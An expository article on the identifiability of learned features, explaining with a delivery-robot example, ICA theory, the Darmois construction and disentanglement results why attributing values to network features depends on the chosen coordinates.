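# Identifiability of learned features and the reading of values from neural networks

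## What does it mean to read values from a network's features?

A neural network turns each input into a long list of numbers, its internal activations, and computes its output from them. This list, treated as a vector, is the network's representation of the input. When the output is a score, such as how good a game position is or how well a chatbot answered, researchers often try to split the score into parts and attribute each part to a feature that the representation encodes. The result looks like a table of how much the network values each feature. Whether the table describes the network or mostly reflects the choices of the person who made it is a question of identifiability, a statistical term for whether the evidence fits only one description or several equally well.

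Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, drew up such tables for agents that move through mazes. They trained the agents to reach an object of a particular colour and shape, using reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error to collect numerical rewards. They then put each agent into mazes with two objects, ran 100 episodes for each of 276 pairs, and counted how often it reached each object first. From these counts they fitted one score per object, as chess federations do for players, so that the gap between two scores predicts the agent's choice. The scores correctly predicted the more frequent choice in 89.73% of the pairs not used in the fit. Brown and Young then averaged the scores of all objects that shared a feature, such as all the crosses, and took the average as a measure of how much the agent values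 that feature.

Colour and shape are the coordinates of this description, the variables that someone uses to describe a state or a representation. A function is additive in a set of coordinates if it is a sum of terms that each depend on only one coordinate. Giving each feature a separate value makes the most sense when the function is at least roughly additive in those features. But the agents received only pixels. The experimenters sorted the objects by colour and shape, and one can compute averages for any other way of sorting them too.

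### Reward and value

In reinforcement learning, a reward is the number that an agent receives at one step. A value function gives each state a number, which is the total future reward expected from that state, usually with later rewards counting for somewhat less. A state that brings no reward itself can therefore have a high value, because reward tends to follow it. So a term in a value function may stand for something that is merely useful, rather than for a final end, which counts for its own sake.

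The two can even have opposite signs. Naderi, Akherati and Chen (2026), in *Visualizing the World Model in an Agent's Value Function*, trained an agent on Crafter, a simplified two-dimensional version of the game Minecraft. The player earns 1 point the first time it completes each of 22 achievements, and gains or loses 0.1 when its health rises or falls. The researchers edited game states one piece at a time and recorded how the agent's value estimate changed. Making a stone pickaxe is one of the achievements, but the estimate generally fell as they added wood, stone and pickaxes to the inventory. In 89.1% of the episode pairs they tested, a late-game inventory lowered the estimate in both early and late scenes. They attribute this to the limited number of rewards in the game, since a full inventory is a sign that the player has already collected many of them. If they are right, the lower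 estimate doesn't mean that the agent dislikes pickaxes.

Their test with water is relevant to whether the estimate is additive. In 82.25% of cases, water in view raised the estimate, and raised it more when the character was weak and thirsty than when its health or water level was full. An additive function would add the same amount for water regardless of the character's health and water level, so nearby water has no single value in these coordinates.

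Looking at a reward model, a network trained on human preferences to score another model's outputs, may not avoid the difficulty, even though its score is supposed to be reward and not value. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) gives the example of Alice, who picks vegetables over ice cream, perhaps because she likes vegetables, or perhaps because she dislikes them but wants to stay healthy. The usual method of fitting a reward model shows people two short stretches of behaviour and assumes that they prefer the one with more reward in it, although people also consider where each stretch leads.

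Suppose two stretches start in the same state and last one step. The reward of the shared start cancels, so the human choice depends on the difference in value between the two end states, but the model can represent it only as a difference in reward. Marklund and colleagues prove that with unlimited data, and comparisons that link all the states, the fitted reward equals the value function plus a constant. With longer stretches, the fitted reward becomes a blend of reward and value.

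The proof depends on their model of how people choose, but the damage can be large where that model holds. In their three-state example, an agent must cross a stepping stone with a reward of −1 to reach a large prize, and then spends a long time in a state with a reward of zero. An agent that maximises the fitted reward stays on the stepping stone forever and averages −1 per step, the worst possible result.

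### A delivery robot in two sets of coordinates

Naderi and colleagues could change one item and hold the rest fixed because Crafter stores its state as a list of separate items. In settings without such a list, researchers have to decide what counts as "the rest", and their decision affects the answer.

A delivery robot's state at the end of a shift might have the value V = 3d + b, where d is the number of deliveries it has made and b is the charge left in its battery. If one unit of charge powers one delivery, a manager might prefer to track t = d + b, the deliveries made plus those the battery can still power. Since b = t − d, the same function in terms of d and t is V = 2d + t.

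| d | b | t = d + b | 3d + b | 2d + t |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2 | 6 | 14 | 14 |
| 5 | 2 | 7 | 17 | 17 |
| 5 | 1 | 6 | 16 | 16 |

The two formulas agree in every state, and both are additive. But the weight on deliveries is 3 in the first and 2 in the second, although d and V are the same in both. In the first formula, the weight is how much one more delivery adds to V when the charge stays the same, as in the step from the first row to the second. In the second formula, it is how much one more delivery adds when the total stays the same, as in the step from the first row to the third. The total can stay at 6 only if the robot spends a unit of charge. If we use u = 4d + b in place of t, V becomes u − d, and the weight on deliveries is −1.

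This is an old source of confusion in calculus. *The second fundamental confusion of calculus*, a forum post that takes its example from Roger Penrose's book *The Road to Reality*, sets X = x and Y = y + x. The derivative with respect to X is then the old derivative in x minus the old one in y (for the robot, 3 − 1 = 2), and the derivative with respect to Y equals the old one in y. Most people expect only the derivative with respect to Y to change, since X is just x.

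The same thing happens with natural quantities. Calculus Subwiki's *Meaning of partial derivative depends on entire coordinate system* describes a country whose military spending depends only on its population and its income per head. Whether spending rises or falls with income per head can depend on whether we hold population or total income fixed, because at a fixed total income, a higher income per head means a smaller population.

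### The rule for any linear readout

Many networks compute their score from the last representation by a linear readout. Write h for the representation and w for a vector of weights; the score is wᵀh, the sum of each weight times its coordinate. Now let A be any invertible matrix. Replace h by Ah, and w by A⁻ᵀw, the inverse transpose of A times w. The new score is

(A⁻ᵀw)ᵀ(Ah) = wᵀA⁻¹Ah = wᵀh,

which is the old score. For the robot, h = (d, b) and w = (3, 1). The matrix with rows (1, 0) and (1, 1) turns h into (d, d + b), and its inverse transpose turns w into (2, 1).

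A change of state follows a different rule from a weight. If the state moves by v in the old coordinates, it moves by Av in the new ones. The step "one more delivery, same charge" is (1, 0) in terms of d and b but (1, 1) in terms of d and t, and its value is still 2 + 1 = 3. Yao, Li and Liu (2026), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, note that programmers store both kinds of object as plain arrays of equal length, which makes them easy to mix up. More generally, they conclude that if rewriting a network's parameters changes some quantity but not the network's function, that quantity belongs to the parameterization and not to the model. Anyone who makes a claim about a representation should therefore say which changes count as mere re-description.

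Cain (2026), in *Gauge Freedom and Metric Dependence in Neural Representation Spaces*, multiplied the hidden representation of a small trained digit classifier by an invertible matrix and put the inverse into the final layer. Every prediction stayed the same, but the cosine similarity between pairs of representations, a common measure of how alike a network treats two inputs, changed by 0.13 on average. Cain also compared each input's ten nearest neighbours before and after the change. Of the neighbours on either list, an average of 72% were on both. In a network trained on colour photographs, the similarities changed less, by 0.05, but the neighbour lists changed about as much.

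Lee and Kondor (2026), in *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes*, prove that if two networks with linear readouts give identical scores on every input, their final representations can differ only by an invertible linear map (plus a shift, if the readout has a constant term). The proof assumes that the representations fill their whole space and that the readout has as many independent outputs as the representation has coordinates. A language model can meet the second condition because it scores every entry in a large vocabulary, but a value function or reward model with a single output cannot, unless its representation is a single number. For example, a robot network could represent its state as 3d + b together with the outdoor temperature, give the temperature a weight of 0, and match the original score everywhere, and no linear map would recover d and b from that representation.

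### What "identifiable up to" means

Hyvärinen, Khemakhem and Monti (2023), in *Identifiability of latent-variable and structural-equation models*, define a statistical model as identifiable if two different settings of its parameters never produce the same distribution of observations. A coin with an unknown chance of heads is identifiable, because enough tosses reveal that chance. Their counterexample is a simulated coin, where a computer draws a hidden number from a bell curve with mean μ and spread σ and prints "heads" if the number is above zero. The chance of heads depends only on the ratio μ/σ, so no number of tosses can distinguish a mean of 1 and a spread of 2 from a mean of 2 and a spread of 4.

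In practice researchers accept some ambiguity. It rarely matters which feature comes first in a list, or whether an object's horizontal position is counted from the left or the right. So researchers call features identifiable "up to" a named set of harmless changes, and how much the weights reveal depends on that set. If only reordering and sign flips are harmless, the robot's weights 3 and 1 may swap places or change sign, but neither can become 2. If every invertible linear map is harmless, the individual weights can't be determined, because a suitable A turns (3, 1) into any other pair except (0, 0).

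*Statistical and Structural Identifiability in Representation Learning* (Nelson, Fumero and colleagues, 2026) separates two properties that earlier work often conflated. Statistical identifiability means that separate optimal training runs produce the same representation, up to a simple transformation. Structural identifiability means that the learned representation matches, again up to a simple transformation, the latent factors behind the data, which are the unobserved variables assumed to have generated it. Runs can produce the same representation without that representation matching the latent factors. The agreement between runs can also be too weak to read values from. For example, Nelson and colleagues restate an earlier result that, given unlimited data and perfect training, models that predict the next word learn the same second-to-last layer every time, but only up to an unknown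 linear map, which preserves no individual weight.

### Four things that might fix the coordinates

Choosing d and b over d and t is arbitrary unless something other than the score supports that choice. The data might support it. If deliveries and charge vary independently across records of many shifts, then deliveries and the total do not, because the total includes the deliveries. A rule that selects independent variables would then pick d and b. But that rule is an assumption, and without further restrictions it is not enough to identify the hidden factors when the observations mix them nonlinearly.

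The value function itself might also help us choose between the two sets of coordinates. The robot's value function doesn't, because it is linear and so additive in both, but a function with curvature can be additive in one set and not the other.

The trained network might instead have preferred axes. If it applies a nonlinear operation to each neuron separately, for example, most choices of A change the network's function, which distinguishes the neurons from other directions. Finding a quantity in a network still does not establish whether or how the network uses it. *Represented but Not Used* (2026) distinguishes the presence of value information from its use. It reports that a linear readout can recover value information from the intermediate layers of language-model agents in two test settings, but that interventions on this information moved the agents' action preferences more consistently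 at later layers.

That leaves the observer's own concepts. People speak of deliveries rather than 4d + b because they care about deliveries, and for many purposes that is reason enough. But human concepts are also variables in a model. John Wentworth (2020) argues in *The Pointers Problem* that human values are functions of latent variables in the human's model of the world. People care whether strangers are actually happy, not about the light that reaches their own eyes or their own estimate of the strangers' happiness. These variables may match nothing in an AI's model, or even nothing in the world, as when someone values the happiness of ghosts. The pointers problem is to find which variables in the world or in another model, if any, correspond to the ones a person's values are about, and to say what "correspond" means.

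People's mistakes can mislead an AI that infers their values from their choices. In Wentworth's opening example, an AI shows a person pictures from several possible worlds and asks for a ranking. The person ranks worlds lower if news photographs show mass graves, but overlooks killings that no picture shows. The AI may conclude from these rankings that people prefer massacres to go unreported. Even perfectly rational choices can leave a value undetermined. If a person cares about strangers whom their actions will never affect, their behaviour carries no information about how much they care.

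The robot's owner faces a small version of the problem, since the owner thinks of a delivery as a parcel in the hands of the person who ordered it, while the robot may represent it as a scan at a doorstep. Wentworth thinks there is sometimes hope of closing such gaps. Even an alien or an AI with a very different model of the world could come to recognise the concept of a tree, because it picks out a pattern that recurs all over the Earth and helps with prediction.

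## Can hidden factors be recovered from data alone?

If the robot's deliveries and battery charge vary independently from shift to shift, the records alone seem to favour those two variables over deliveries and the total. Researchers have used this idea to build methods that search data for independent hidden factors. These methods are guaranteed to recover the factors when the observations are weighted sums of them and at most one factor follows a bell curve. No such guarantee is possible for arbitrary data.

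### Gaussian factors can be rotated

Factor analysis is a statistical method that explains a set of measurements by a few hidden factors. A psychologist might use it to explain pupils' scores on a dozen tests by their verbal and spatial ability. If we ignore measurement noise, the model is x = As, where x lists the measurements, s lists the factors, and the matrix A holds the weight of each factor in each measurement. The classical version assumes that the factors are independent and that each has a Gaussian distribution (a bell curve) with mean zero and variance one.

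Hyvärinen and colleagues explain why nobody can recover such factors from the measurements. The joint density of n of them is

p(s) = (2π)^(−n/2) exp(−‖s‖²/2),

which depends only on ‖s‖, the distance from the origin. With two factors, a plot of many cases is a round cloud, and a round cloud looks the same after any rotation. So if R is a rotation, the rotated factors Rs are again independent Gaussians with a variance of one. Combined with the weights AR⁻¹ they give the same measurements as before, because AR⁻¹Rs = As.

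More data doesn't help, because the covariances alone determine a zero-mean Gaussian distribution, and n measurements have only about n²/2 of them. With n factors, A has n² entries, about twice as many unknowns as equations.

This means that an observer who relies on independence can't tell a robot that values two things from a robot that values one. Suppose the robot's deliveries d and charge b are independent Gaussians, each measured from its average in units of its own standard deviation. The value is still 3d + b. Then p = (d + b)/√2 and q = (b − d)/√2 are also independent Gaussians, and the value is about 2.83p − 1.41q. A different rotation gives another independent pair, p = (3d + b)/√10 and q = (3b − d)/√10. With this pair, the value is about 3.16p, and q has a weight of zero.

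### Linear mixtures with at most one Gaussian factor

*Independent Component Analysis* (Hyvärinen and Oja, 1999) gives the example of two people talking at the same time in a room with two microphones. Each microphone records a weighted sum of the two voices. Independent component analysis (ICA) tries to recover the voices from the recordings without knowing the weights. *Independent Component Analysis, a new concept?* (Comon, 1994) defines ICA as the search for a linear transformation that makes the components as independent as possible. It also proves that if the factors are independent and at most one of them is Gaussian, the data determine the matrix of weights, A, up to the order and scale of its columns.

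The bell curve is the exception because of what remains unknown after whitening, a first step in which analysts transform the measurements so that they are uncorrelated and each have a variance of one. Only a rotation, possibly with a reflection, is left to find. Correlations can't be used to find it because they are zero at every angle, so any further information has to come from other features of the distribution.

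Two independent factors that are evenly spread between −1 and 1 fill a square when plotted against each other. If the square is turned by 45 degrees, it stands on one corner. When the first coordinate is now close to its maximum, the second must be close to zero, but when the first is close to zero, the second can be large or small. The new coordinates are therefore dependent, even though they are uncorrelated. An observer who turns the square until the dependence disappears will stop only when its sides line up with the axes.

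For smooth densities the argument takes a few lines of calculus. Let ℓ₁ and ℓ₂ be the logarithms of the densities of the two factors. The factors are independent, so their joint log density is the sum ℓ₁(s₁) + ℓ₂(s₂). Rotate them by an angle θ, call the new coordinates y₁ and y₂, and differentiate once in each:

∂² log p / ∂y₁∂y₂ = sin θ cos θ · [ℓ₂″(s₂) − ℓ₁″(s₁)].

If y₁ and y₂ are also independent, their log density is a sum of separate terms too, so this mixed derivative must be zero everywhere. That is true if θ is a multiple of 90 degrees, which only swaps the factors or flips their signs. For any other θ, ℓ₁″(s₁) must equal ℓ₂″(s₂) for every combination of s₁ and s₂. Since s₁ and s₂ vary freely, both sides must be the same constant. A log density with a constant second derivative is a parabola, and only Gaussians have one, so both factors must be Gaussian. If only one factor is Gaussian,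 θ must still be a multiple of 90 degrees, because one second derivative is constant and the other varies.

Hyvärinen and colleagues give the same argument for any number of factors, and *A New Concept for Separability Problems in Blind Source Separation* also bases a short proof on second derivatives of the log density. A more intuitive version uses the central limit theorem. Sums of independent variables tend to be closer to Gaussian than the variables themselves, so one can find the factors by looking for the least Gaussian combinations of the measurements.

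ICA still leaves each factor's scale undetermined, which is easy to overlook when the factors are supposed to carry values. Researchers usually set each factor's variance to one by convention, because the real variance is not identifiable. So even if ICA recovers deliveries and charge perfectly apart from their scale, weights of 3 and 1 mean only that a typical swing in deliveries changes the value three times as much as a typical swing in charge.

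Real factors are rarely fully independent, but the theorem holds under a weaker assumption. In *Beyond independent component analysis*, Ribot, Seigal and Zwiernik (2025) assume only that knowing one factor never changes the expected value of another. Two factors that swing widely in the same weeks can satisfy this condition, provided that neither one's movement helps predict the direction of the other's. They prove that A is still recoverable, again up to order and scale, except for special distributions. One sufficient condition is that at most one factor has zero skewness. They also prove that if knowing one factor changes the expected value of even one other, A is in general no longer recoverable from the higher-order statistics they use.

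### Nonlinear mixtures and the Darmois construction

Pixel values depend nonlinearly on the objects in front of the camera. If an object turns by ten degrees, some pixels brighten and others darken, and the pattern depends on the starting angle. The natural model for such data is x = f(s), where the mixing function f may be any smooth, invertible function. Independence and non-Gaussianity are enough to recover the factors when the data are weighted sums of them, but not in this more general model.

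The statistician Georges Darmois showed why in 1952. Take two observed variables x₁ and x₂, and define a new one as

z = P(x₂ < ξ₂ | x₁ = ξ₁),

where ξ₁ and ξ₂ are the values observed in a given case. This is the percentile of x₂ among all the cases with the same x₁. If x₁ is a person's height and x₂ their weight, z is their weight percentile among people of the same height. A tenth of the people of any given height are in the lightest tenth for that height, and the same goes for every other percentile. So z has the same distribution at every height, which makes it independent of height.

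Height and z, a person's weight percentile among people of the same height, determine weight, so together they account for the data completely. But one could also start with weight and compute height percentiles among people of the same weight, or start with any smooth mixture of height and weight. *Nonlinear ICA Using Auxiliary Variables* (Hyvärinen, Sasaki and Turner, 2018) calls this result absurd, because any observed variable could count as an independent component. Knowing the distributions of the true factors doesn't help either, since one can stretch each new variable to give it the required distribution.

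Gresele, von Kügelgen and colleagues describe the version for more variables in *Independent mechanism analysis, a new concept?* (2021). It takes each variable's percentile among cases that agree on all the earlier variables. They point out that this yields independent components even when the true factors were dependent. An algorithm's finding independent components in a set of pictures is therefore no evidence that the pictures came from independent factors.

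The same construction allows the robot's total to be a factor again. Suppose that deliveries d and charge b, each rescaled to run from 0 to 1, are independent and evenly spread. Let the first factor be the total t = d + b, and let the second be r, the rank of d among shifts with the same total, written as a fraction. These factors are independent, although linear ICA would have ruled out the total. When t is at most 1, d is evenly spread between 0 and t, so r = d/t. For example, a shift with d = 0.2 and b = 0.6 has t = 0.8 and r = 0.25. In this range, the value 3d + b becomes t(1 + 2r), which is not additive in t and r.

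Hyvärinen and Pajunen (1998), in *On existence and uniqueness of solutions in nonlinear independent component analysis*, proved that there are always infinitely many solutions if the mixing function is unrestricted, and showed how to construct families of them. Hyvärinen adds in *Publications*, an annotated list of papers, that the 1999 journal version concerns data with no temporal structure. That version also restores identifiability by strongly restricting the nonlinearity.

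Recovering the factors therefore requires either extra information, such as an auxiliary variable like time that changes their distribution, or stronger assumptions about the mixing. Buchholz, Besserve and Schölkopf (2022) take the second approach in *Function Classes for Identifiable Nonlinear Independent Component Analysis*. They prove that if the mixing preserves angles locally and there are three or more factors, at most one of them Gaussian, then under mild conditions the factors can be recovered except for their order, their signs, a shift, and one common scale. But few functions preserve angles locally unless there are more measurements than factors.

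### The impossibility theorem of 2019

In the late 2010s many researchers tried to train networks on unlabelled pictures to produce disentangled representations, in which each coordinate responds to only one latent factor. *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (Locatello, Bauer and colleagues, 2019) proved that no unsupervised method can do this for arbitrary data. Its Theorem 1, where z denotes the factors, is as follows.

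Let z have d > 1 coordinates and a density that factorizes, p(z) = p(z₁)p(z₂)⋯p(z_d). Then infinitely many bijective functions f map the support of z (the set of values it can take) onto itself and meet both of these conditions:

- ∂fᵢ(u)/∂uⱼ ≠ 0 for almost every u, for all i and j;
- P(z ≤ u) = P(f(z) ≤ u) for every u in the support.

The first condition means that a small change in any old factor changes every new one, so the two sets are completely entangled. The second means that the new factors have the same distribution as the old ones.

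The proof constructs f by reducing every case to the round Gaussian cloud:

1. Replace each factor by its percentile, gᵢ(v) = P(zᵢ ≤ vᵢ). The results are independent and evenly spread between 0 and 1.
2. Turn each percentile into a Gaussian variable with hᵢ(v) = ψ⁻¹(vᵢ), where ψ is the cumulative distribution function of a Gaussian with mean zero and variance one.
3. Multiply by an orthogonal matrix A, which rotates or reflects the cloud, and choose one with no zero entries. The results are still independent Gaussians.
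4. Undo the first two steps. Altogether, f(u) = g⁻¹(h⁻¹(A h(g(u)))).

Only the third step combines different coordinates, so by the chain rule ∂fᵢ/∂uⱼ equals Aᵢⱼ multiplied and divided by nonzero derivatives. To get infinitely many such matrices, Locatello and colleagues pick any α between 0 and 0.5 and set A = I − 2vvᵀ, where the first entry of the vector v is √α and every other entry is √((1 − α)/(d − 1)).

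The steps are easy to follow for two factors evenly spread between 0 and 1, with a 45-degree rotation as the middle step. Because the factors are evenly spread over this range, each value is already its own percentile.

| Old factors | As Gaussian variables | After the rotation | New factors |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.50, 0.84) | (0.00, 0.99) | (−0.70, 0.70) | (0.24, 0.76) |
| (0.60, 0.84) | (0.25, 0.99) | (−0.52, 0.88) | (0.30, 0.81) |

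Between the two rows, only the first old factor changes, but both new factors change. An ordinary rotation would have left the square standing on its corner, and linear ICA could have detected the rotation. This function also bends the rotated square back into the original square and spreads the cases evenly over it.

Now suppose that a network's score is simply the first of the old factors. In terms of the new factors y₁ and y₂, the same score is

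ψ((ψ⁻¹(y₁) + ψ⁻¹(y₂))/√2),

which depends on both equally. Someone with the old factors would report that the network values one thing and ignores the other, and someone with the new factors would report that it values both alike. Nothing in the distribution of the pictures favours either report.

The theorem limits what learning methods can recover from pictures alone. Suppose z generates the pictures in one world, and f(z) generates them in another through a process that first undoes f. Both worlds produce the same pictures with the same frequencies, so a learning method that receives only pictures has to return the same representation in both. If that representation is disentangled in one world, it is entangled in the other. The same researchers stress in *A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020) that even infinitely many pictures would not help.

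Much of this was already known for nonlinear ICA. Locatello and colleagues consider their main new contribution to be the explicit construction of completely entangled factors, and they note that it works even for distributions without rotational symmetry. The theorem covers only independent factors, though they expect a similar result for dependent ones. Gresele and colleagues use the Darmois construction to reach the broader conclusion that no fixed assumption about how the factors are distributed is enough to identify them when the data are independent draws from one distribution.

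The theorem rules out a guarantee for arbitrary data, but Locatello and colleagues say explicitly that it doesn't make the task hopeless in practice. Every learning method has inductive biases, which are built-in tendencies to produce some solutions rather than others that fit the data equally well. A method may therefore find z and never f(z), but it will do so reliably only if its biases lead it to a particular kind of solution and the true factors are of that kind.

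The function f is also strange. It depends on the exact distribution of the factors, so the process in the second world would have to be finely tuned to that distribution. Gresele and colleagues take this as a reason to look for principled assumptions that exclude such solutions. They suggest that in the room with several speakers, nobody arranged the speakers' positions to suit one another or the microphones. They express this as a condition on the mixing function, which requires the separate factors to move the observations in perpendicular directions at every point. They show that the condition excludes a large class of the known counterexamples. But it is a hypothesis about the world, and they don't claim that the data alone can establish it.

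### What happened in 12,000 training runs

Locatello and colleagues ran an experiment, unusually large for its time, to test whether the biases of existing methods were good enough. All six methods they tested were variants of the variational autoencoder (VAE), which consists of two networks. The encoder turns a picture into a mean and a variance for each coordinate of a short vector (ten coordinates in this experiment). The decoder reconstructs the picture from a vector sampled from the Gaussian with those means and variances. Training rewards good reconstructions and penalises the encoder for departing from a standard Gaussian with independent coordinates.

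Each of the six methods adds some pressure towards disentanglement. The β-VAE, for example, multiplies the penalty by a number β, usually above 1, and the FactorVAE penalises statistical dependence between the coordinates. The researchers tried six strengths of this pressure for each method on seven data sets, and trained every combination with 50 random seeds, which set the chance elements of training. This produced more than 12,000 models. The data sets contain pictures of simple objects with known factors, such as position and shape.

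They scored the results with six measures of disentanglement. One of these, the FactorVAE score, is computed by holding one factor fixed while the others vary, then finding the coordinate of the representation that varies least relative to its usual spread. If the representation is disentangled, one can tell from this coordinate which factor was fixed.

On average, the choice of method alone explained 37% of the variance in the scores. Method and strength together explained 59%, and the remaining 41% came from the random seed. In many cases a lucky run with a poor setting scored higher than an unlucky run with a good one. The researchers fixed the range of settings in advance, so some methods might have done better with settings outside that range. But it is hard to read a network's values from a representation that depends this much on the seed.

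Unreliable runs would be less of a problem if practitioners could pick out the good ones. But quantities computable without labels, such as reconstruction error, showed no clear relation to disentanglement. The researchers therefore tested whether good settings carry over to other measures and data sets. In each trial, they chose the setting that scored best on one measure and one data set, then compared a model trained with that setting and a different seed to a model picked at random. The model with the chosen setting did at least as well in 80.7% of trials when the measure and data set stayed the same, 62.6% with a new measure, 59.3% with a new data set, and 54.9% with both new. Random picks would reach about 50%, or slightly more because ties count as successes. The 80.7% result is of little use in practice, because choosing the best setting on a data set requires knowing its true factors.

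Two further results went against common assumptions. The methods mostly made the coordinates of the randomly drawn vectors uncorrelated, but for all but one method, the coordinates of the means, which people normally use as the representation, stayed correlated. Higher disentanglement scores also did not reliably help a classifier learn from fewer examples, though the researchers advise caution because few of their models were well disentangled. A longer version, *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020), extended the study to more than 14,000 models and eight data sets and reached the same main conclusions.

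These results cover the methods of 2019, and the percentages are little guide to later ones. However, the theorem shows that a penalty on dependence between coordinates can't be what leads a network to the true factors, because the penalty is zero for both the true factors and f(z).

### Why autoencoders sometimes find the factors anyway

Some of these models separated the factors well, and Buchholz and colleagues note that VAEs often recover meaningful factors. This is surprising at first because a VAE assumes Gaussian factors with equal variance. Hyvärinen and colleagues observe that this assumption adds the old rotation problem to the nonlinear one.

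What breaks the symmetry is a shortcut in the encoder, which gives each coordinate its own variance but no correlations. The effect is easiest to see with a linear decoder, x = Wz plus a fixed amount of noise with variance σ². The vectors z that could have produced a given picture then form a Gaussian cloud with the covariance matrix

(I + WᵀW/σ²)⁻¹.

Rotating the factors replaces W by WR. This leaves the distribution of the pictures unchanged but changes the cloud, because WᵀW becomes RᵀWᵀWR. The encoder can match the cloud exactly only if this new matrix is diagonal, which means the columns of WR are perpendicular. Any mismatch lowers the training objective, so training pushes the decoder towards rotations that make the columns perpendicular. If those columns also differ in length, only the order and signs of the factors remain undetermined.

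Nonlinear decoders seem to behave similarly. According to Buchholz and colleagues, many studies have shown that VAE training promotes right angles between the directions in which different coordinates change the picture, and experiments suggest that this bias helps disentanglement. Gresele and colleagues propose the same property as an assumption about the world. Buchholz and colleagues prove that mixing functions with this property are locally identifiable, which roughly means that gradually deforming the right solution can't produce a wrong one, though wrong solutions may still exist further away. Even this local guarantee fails if they instead assume that the mixing preserves volume.

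The β-VAE adds a second bias by limiting how much information the short vector can carry. *A Sober Look* attributes to Burgess and colleagues the argument that a network with little capacity must specialise in the factor that contributes most to a good reconstruction. If the capacity then grows slowly, the network can add the other factors one at a time. The *Commentary* gives a related intuition, that the true factors are the most efficient way to compress the pictures. Neither is a proof, and both depend on some factors mattering more to the picture than others.

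When the world doesn't fit these biases, the same mechanism gives a wrong answer. Suppose one factor brightens the first of two pixels and another brightens both equally, so the columns of W are (1, 0) and (1, 1), which are not at right angles. The linear VAE above will learn a rotation in which each coordinate blends the two factors, with weights of about 0.85 and 0.53, ignoring signs. Its reconstructions will be good, and a different seed will lead to the same blend. If the factors are not Gaussian, running linear ICA on the learned representation could still undo the rotation. If they are Gaussian, only someone who already knows the factors could notice the error.

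## What extra information makes hidden factors recoverable?

Suppose again that one Gaussian factor brightens the first of two pixels and another brightens both. An observer can't separate the two using pictures from a single day. But suppose the first factor varies twice as much on Tuesday as on Monday, while the second behaves the same on both days. The observer can rescale Monday's data into a round cloud. The same rescaling turns Tuesday's data into an ellipse whose long axis is the direction of the first factor.

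The day is the auxiliary variable here because it changes the distribution of the factors. Other theorems require a restricted mixing function or experiments that change one factor at a time.

### Auxiliary variables

Hyvärinen and Morioka (2016), in *Unsupervised Feature Extraction by Time-Contrastive Learning and Nonlinear ICA*, extended this idea to nonlinear mixtures. They cut a time series into segments and assume that the same smooth, invertible function f produces the observations x = f(s) in all of them. Within a segment the n factors are independent, and factor i has the log density

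bᵢ(sᵢ) + λ(τ,i) qᵢ(sᵢ) + constant,

where τ is the segment. The functions bᵢ and qᵢ never change, but the number λ(τ,i) does. If bᵢ is zero and qᵢ(sᵢ) = sᵢ², for example, the factor is Gaussian with mean zero, and λ sets its variance.

Hyvärinen and colleagues sketch a short proof that compares the segments:

1. Write the log density of an observation. If g is the inverse of f, then sᵢ = gᵢ(x) and log p_τ(x) = Σᵢ [bᵢ(sᵢ) + λ(τ,i) qᵢ(sᵢ)] + log |det J(x)| + constant. The Jacobian J holds the derivatives of g, and its determinant measures how much g stretches volumes near x. This term is the main obstacle, because f is unknown.
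2. Subtract the same expression for segment 0. The mixing is the same in both segments, so the Jacobian term cancels, and so do the bᵢ. What remains is log p_τ(x) − log p₀(x) = Σᵢ [λ(τ,i) − λ(0,i)] qᵢ(sᵢ) + constant.
3. Suppose a rival model, with factors s̃ᵢ and functions q̃ᵢ, fits the data equally well. The left side depends only on the data, so both models must agree on the right side. With n segments besides segment 0 there are n such equations. If the matrix of differences in λ is invertible, they give q̃(s̃) = A q(s) + c for some invertible matrix A.
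4. Show that A only reorders and rescales.

Suppose a camera films the delivery robot. Let d be the robot's deliveries and b its charge, each measured from its average. Both are Gaussian, with variances that differ across three segments.

| Segment | Variance of d | Variance of b | Log density relative to segment 0, without constants |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 2 | 4 | d²/4 + 3b²/8 |
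| 2 | 4 | 2 | 3d²/8 + b²/4 |

An observer can estimate the last column for any picture without knowing d or b. If L₁ and L₂ are the last two entries, then, apart from constants, d² = 4.8L₂ − 3.2L₁ and b² = 4.8L₁ − 3.2L₂. The observer doesn't know these coefficients, but does know that d² and b² are combinations of L₁ and L₂.

Segments 0 and 1 would not be enough to recover d and b. An entangling map could slide every point along its curve of constant L₁, which is an ellipse in d and b, at a speed that preserves the density in segment 0. The map would also preserve the density in segment 1, because the two densities differ only by a factor that depends on L₁. But the ellipses of L₂ have a different shape, so the sliding would change the density in the third segment. The third segment would not help if the two variances always changed together, say to 2 and 2 and then to 4 and 4, because L₁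 and L₂ would both be multiples of d² + b², which no rotation changes.

For the last step, Hyvärinen and Morioka apply linear ICA to the recovered values of q, which requires the factors to be independent over the whole recording as well as within each segment. Khemakhem, Kingma and colleagues (2019), in *Variational Autoencoders and Nonlinear ICA*, prove that independence over the whole recording is unnecessary if each q both rises and falls, as the square function does.

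To see why in the example, suppose a rival factor e satisfies e² = αd² + βb² + γ. The left side reaches its minimum wherever e is zero, which is along a whole curve. If α and β are both positive, the right side reaches its minimum only at the point d = b = 0, and if either is negative, it has no minimum. So α or β must be zero, and e depends on only one of the robot's factors.

This argument fails if the segments shift the averages of Gaussian factors but don't change their variances. The function q is then sᵢ, and e could equal αd + βb. Khemakhem and colleagues prove that a rotation of the factors, with adjusted averages, fits such data equally well. The robot's value 3d + b could again be 3.16 times a single factor, no matter how many segments there are.

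If both the averages and the variances change, each factor has two functions q, and the theorem of Khemakhem and colleagues requires 2n + 1 segments, or five for two factors. Hyvärinen, Sasaki and Turner (2019) drop the formula with λ and q in *Nonlinear ICA Using Auxiliary Variables and Generalized Contrastive Learning*, but they also need at least 2n + 1 values of the auxiliary variable. These values must affect the factors in sufficiently diverse ways. They consider all their assumptions weak except this one.

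The auxiliary variable can also be a class label, the country the data came from, or the sound that accompanies a video. The factors must be independent once this variable is known, so not every function of the observations will work. For example, if an observer groups the robot's records by the total d + b, more deliveries mean less charge within each group, so the factors are not independent.

Even when recovery succeeds, the order of the factors remains unknown, and each factor is recovered only up to its own unknown function. Unless the observer knows q, they can't tell d from d³ using the data.

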